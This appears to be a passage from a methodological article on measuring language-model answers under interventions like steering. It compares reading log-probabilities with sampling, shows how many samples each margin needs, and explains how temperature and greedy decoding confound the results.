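One alternative is to keep the reasoning text fixed and apply the intervention only while the model processes it, as in the fixed-text version of the zone experiment. This measures the direct effect on the answer but excludes any effect through the reasoning. Another is to insert an empty reasoning block and read the next token, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did to predict whether a reply would be boilerplate. The predictions were good, but a model that has skipped its reasoning may answer differently from one that has not.

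Models can also produce reasoning that the researcher didn't plan for. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Qwen3.5 sometimes opened a reasoning block when answering short factual questions. The study allowed these replies up to 384 more tokens and counted an answer as invalid if the block still hadn't closed, which left 121 of 4,000 greedy answers invalid. At the main steering strength, 108 answers were invalid, compared with 124 in a rerun without steering, so steering had little effect on format. But 17 of the 108 were in one group of 123 questions, and losing 14% of that group's answers could matter. The study counted invalid answers separately in both conditions, which keeps them from being mistaken for wrong answers or refusals.

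### Why researchers sample, and what it costs

Commercial interfaces often hide the numbers that a log-probability measure needs. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an option's log-probability can't be read if an intervention moves it out of the top 20. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) could get log-probabilities for GPT-4o in *MORABLES*, a benchmark on the morals of fables, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or two reasoning models. *Do Stop Me Now* obtained the top 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the same year, so access can depend on the service as well as the model.

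When a model's answer probabilities are hidden, or depend on reasoning that varies between replies, researchers usually estimate how often it gives an answer by sampling repeatedly. If the answer has probability p and they sample n replies, the standard error of its estimated log-odds is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The next table shows how many replies are needed to reduce this error to 0.2 nats for a question with two possible answers.

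| Margin | Probability of the answer | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| −2 | 12% | 240 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1,400 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 75,000 |
| −12 | 0.0006% | 4 million |

Reading the logits gives any of these margins for a single-token answer in one forward pass. Sampling, though practical for questions near even odds, is impractical for control questions on which the model is almost certain. A general shift towards "yes" is easiest to miss on those control questions.

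For a fixed total number of replies, sampling one reply to each of many questions gives a more precise estimate of the average rate over a large population of questions than sampling many replies to each of a few. Finding which questions changed requires repeated replies to the same question. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* collected 20,000 sampled answers and 4,000 greedy ones, or five sampled answers for every greedy one. If an alternative answer has a probability of 20%, five replies will miss it about a third of the time, so five matching replies don't show that the model always gives the same answer.

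Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of getting answers from models, using 32 million simulated survey answers, and their results also suggest letting the model write its choice. They reworded or reversed the options and measured how well the answers agreed across these changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Free text that the same model then classified scored 0.76, and a forced choice within a fixed output format scored 0.74. The researchers judged the methods mainly by how well they predicted human responses, so their advice against token probabilities doesn't automatically apply to experiments on a model's internals. The low agreement is still a reason for caution about treating the most probable letter as the model's choice.

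### Sampled answers still depend on temperature

Sampled answers are discrete, but their frequencies change with β, as the three-token example showed, while the greedy answer stays the same. The temperature confound therefore affects comparisons of sampled rates with and without an intervention as much as it affects comparisons of probabilities.

Marcuzzo and colleagues compared the letters that models generated with the letters that had the highest log-probability on 100 fables. At temperature 0, the two are always the same. At temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B's sampled letters were right 70.0% of the time and its top letters 71.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are within the variation between runs, as we would expect if the models were confident on most questions.

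Temperature had a larger effect on longer replies. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that raising it made written answers less consistent, but also made models refuse less often and made their written answers match the first token more often. If steering lowers the refusal rate, the cause could therefore be a flatter output distribution rather than a specific effect on refusal.

Greedy decoding avoids this, but when the model reasons at length, it gives only one of many possible paths. Suppose an intervention slightly disturbs the logits and changes the top token at 1% of positions. Over 500 tokens of reasoning, the chance that the text stays identical is 0.7%. The model may still reach the same conclusion in different words, but if the conclusion changes, the cause could be an early near-tie between tokens that is unrelated to the hypothesis. Sampling many replies averages over such accidents.

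If researchers can set the temperature, they can adapt the entropy-matched control to sampled answers. They sample the unaltered model at several temperatures and check whether any temperature reproduces the answer rates found under the intervention.
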